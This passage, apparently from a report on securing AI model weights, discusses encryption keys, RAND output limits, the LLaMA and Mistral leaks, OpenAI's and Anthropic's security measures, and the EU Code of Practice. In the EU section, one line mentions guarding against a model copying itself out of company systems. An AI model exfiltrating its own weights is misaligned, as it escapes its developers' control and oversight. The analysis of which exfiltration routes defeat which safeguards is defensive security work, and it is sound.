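None of these limits would stop the key from getting out, because it is short enough that a thief could write it on a slip of paper as 64 letters and digits. A thief who already has the encrypted weights needs only the key to decrypt them.

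The company should therefore restrict the movement of encrypted copies as strictly as that of unencrypted ones. It can also keep the key in hardware that never releases it, as RAND recommends for SL4. An intruder on the serving machine might still reach the decrypted weights through a software flaw, but would have to get the whole terabyte past the limit on outgoing data.

Such a limit is difficult to apply to a public chatbot because its answers are outgoing data too. RAND suggests that at SL4, the data leaving a protected area in a year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights, though it says the right figure needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, 5% is 50 GB a year, or roughly 1,600 bytes per second. At about four bytes per token, that allows 400 tokens per second. A service answering 100 people at once, at 40 tokens per second each, would need 4,000 tokens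 per second, ten times the limit.

A company could divide its service into more protected areas, each with its own output allowance, but it would then have more copies of the weights to guard. This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought they would do little good and seriously disrupt legitimate work.

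### The leak of Meta's LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Nobody had to break into Meta's servers, because people outside the company already had copies.

Stronger encryption would not have prevented this. Meta could have encrypted the download, but it would have had to give the key to every approved researcher. Once decrypted, the weights would have been an ordinary file that any of them could pass on. Approval by two people would not have helped either, since Meta had meant to give the researchers access.

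Meta could have kept more control by running LLaMA on its own servers and letting researchers send it questions. But that would have prevented many of them from examining or changing the weights, and being able to do so was a large part of the model's appeal. A licence can forbid people to share a model, but it cannot recover copies that someone has shared anyway.

RAND says there was arguably a second irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. The model belonged to the French company Mistral, whose chief executive said in January 2024 that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. After such a leak, encrypting the owner's remaining copies can no longer keep the weights secret.

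### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed or promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies protecting model weights as a common element of twelve companies' policies. The companies differ in how much they say about encryption.

In its 2024 proposals for secure infrastructure, OpenAI explains that a chatbot's weights are harder to protect than some other valuable secrets because they have to be on machines that answer requests from the internet. The owner of a large amount of cryptocurrency, for example, can keep the key on a device with no internet connection.

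OpenAI proposed that the industry develop ways to keep weights encrypted until they are loaded onto a GPU. The company could also encrypt them for particular GPUs, so a thief could not decrypt them on any other machine. Cloud engineers and data-centre technicians would be unable to access the weights without authorisation. OpenAI also proposed research into switches that could wipe a data centre's data remotely after a break-in. Confidential GPUs had only just come onto the market, and OpenAI warned that they would probably have flaws, as confidential processors had.

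Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter internal standard called ASL-3. In its announcement, Anthropic describes more than 100 security measures, including two-person approval for access to the weights and a rule that employees' computers may run only approved programs, but does not mention encrypting the weights. Anthropic may well have encrypted them, but the measures it described are the ones that matter most once an attacker has a valid login.

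ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Anthropic's policy at the time covered basic threats from its own employees but excluded insiders who were sophisticated or worked for a state. The standard may therefore not have been designed to stop a carefully recruited employee.

Anthropic (2026) introduced a new version of the policy behind this standard in February, partly because it doubted that one company could meet the highest security requirements alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. The company now publishes its security goals in a separate roadmap, which it can change. It leaves some details out of the public version to avoid helping attackers. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well the company protects its weights.

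In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the change, arguing that Anthropic now has almost no meaningful commitments about when it may release a model. The company says it will try not to weaken its goals merely because it has failed to meet them.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union is more specific about encryption. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code published in July 2025, and independent experts led the drafting. The chapter describes one way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

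Companies that sign this part of the code agree to protect unreleased weights in storage and in transit. The code recommends encrypting the weights with at least 256-bit security and keeping the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in the computer. As with a key service, software with permission to use the chip can still decrypt the weights.

The code also says companies should decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep data after the power goes off. This would rule out saving a decrypted copy to a server's disk. The code recommends confidential computing "as appropriate", which leaves companies considerable freedom to decide when to use it.

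Other measures are aimed at thieves whom encryption would not stop. Each company should keep a register of every device that stores the weights, and its systems should raise an alert if someone copies the weights to a device it does not manage. It should limit outgoing data, check the backgrounds of people who could reach the weights, and guard against a model copying itself out of the company's systems. A company may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim.

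The code exempts a model if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. For other models, the company must list the attackers it intends to stop and explain to the EU's AI Office how its measures would stop them. The list must include insiders and outside attackers without state backing, but the company decides which other attackers to expect.
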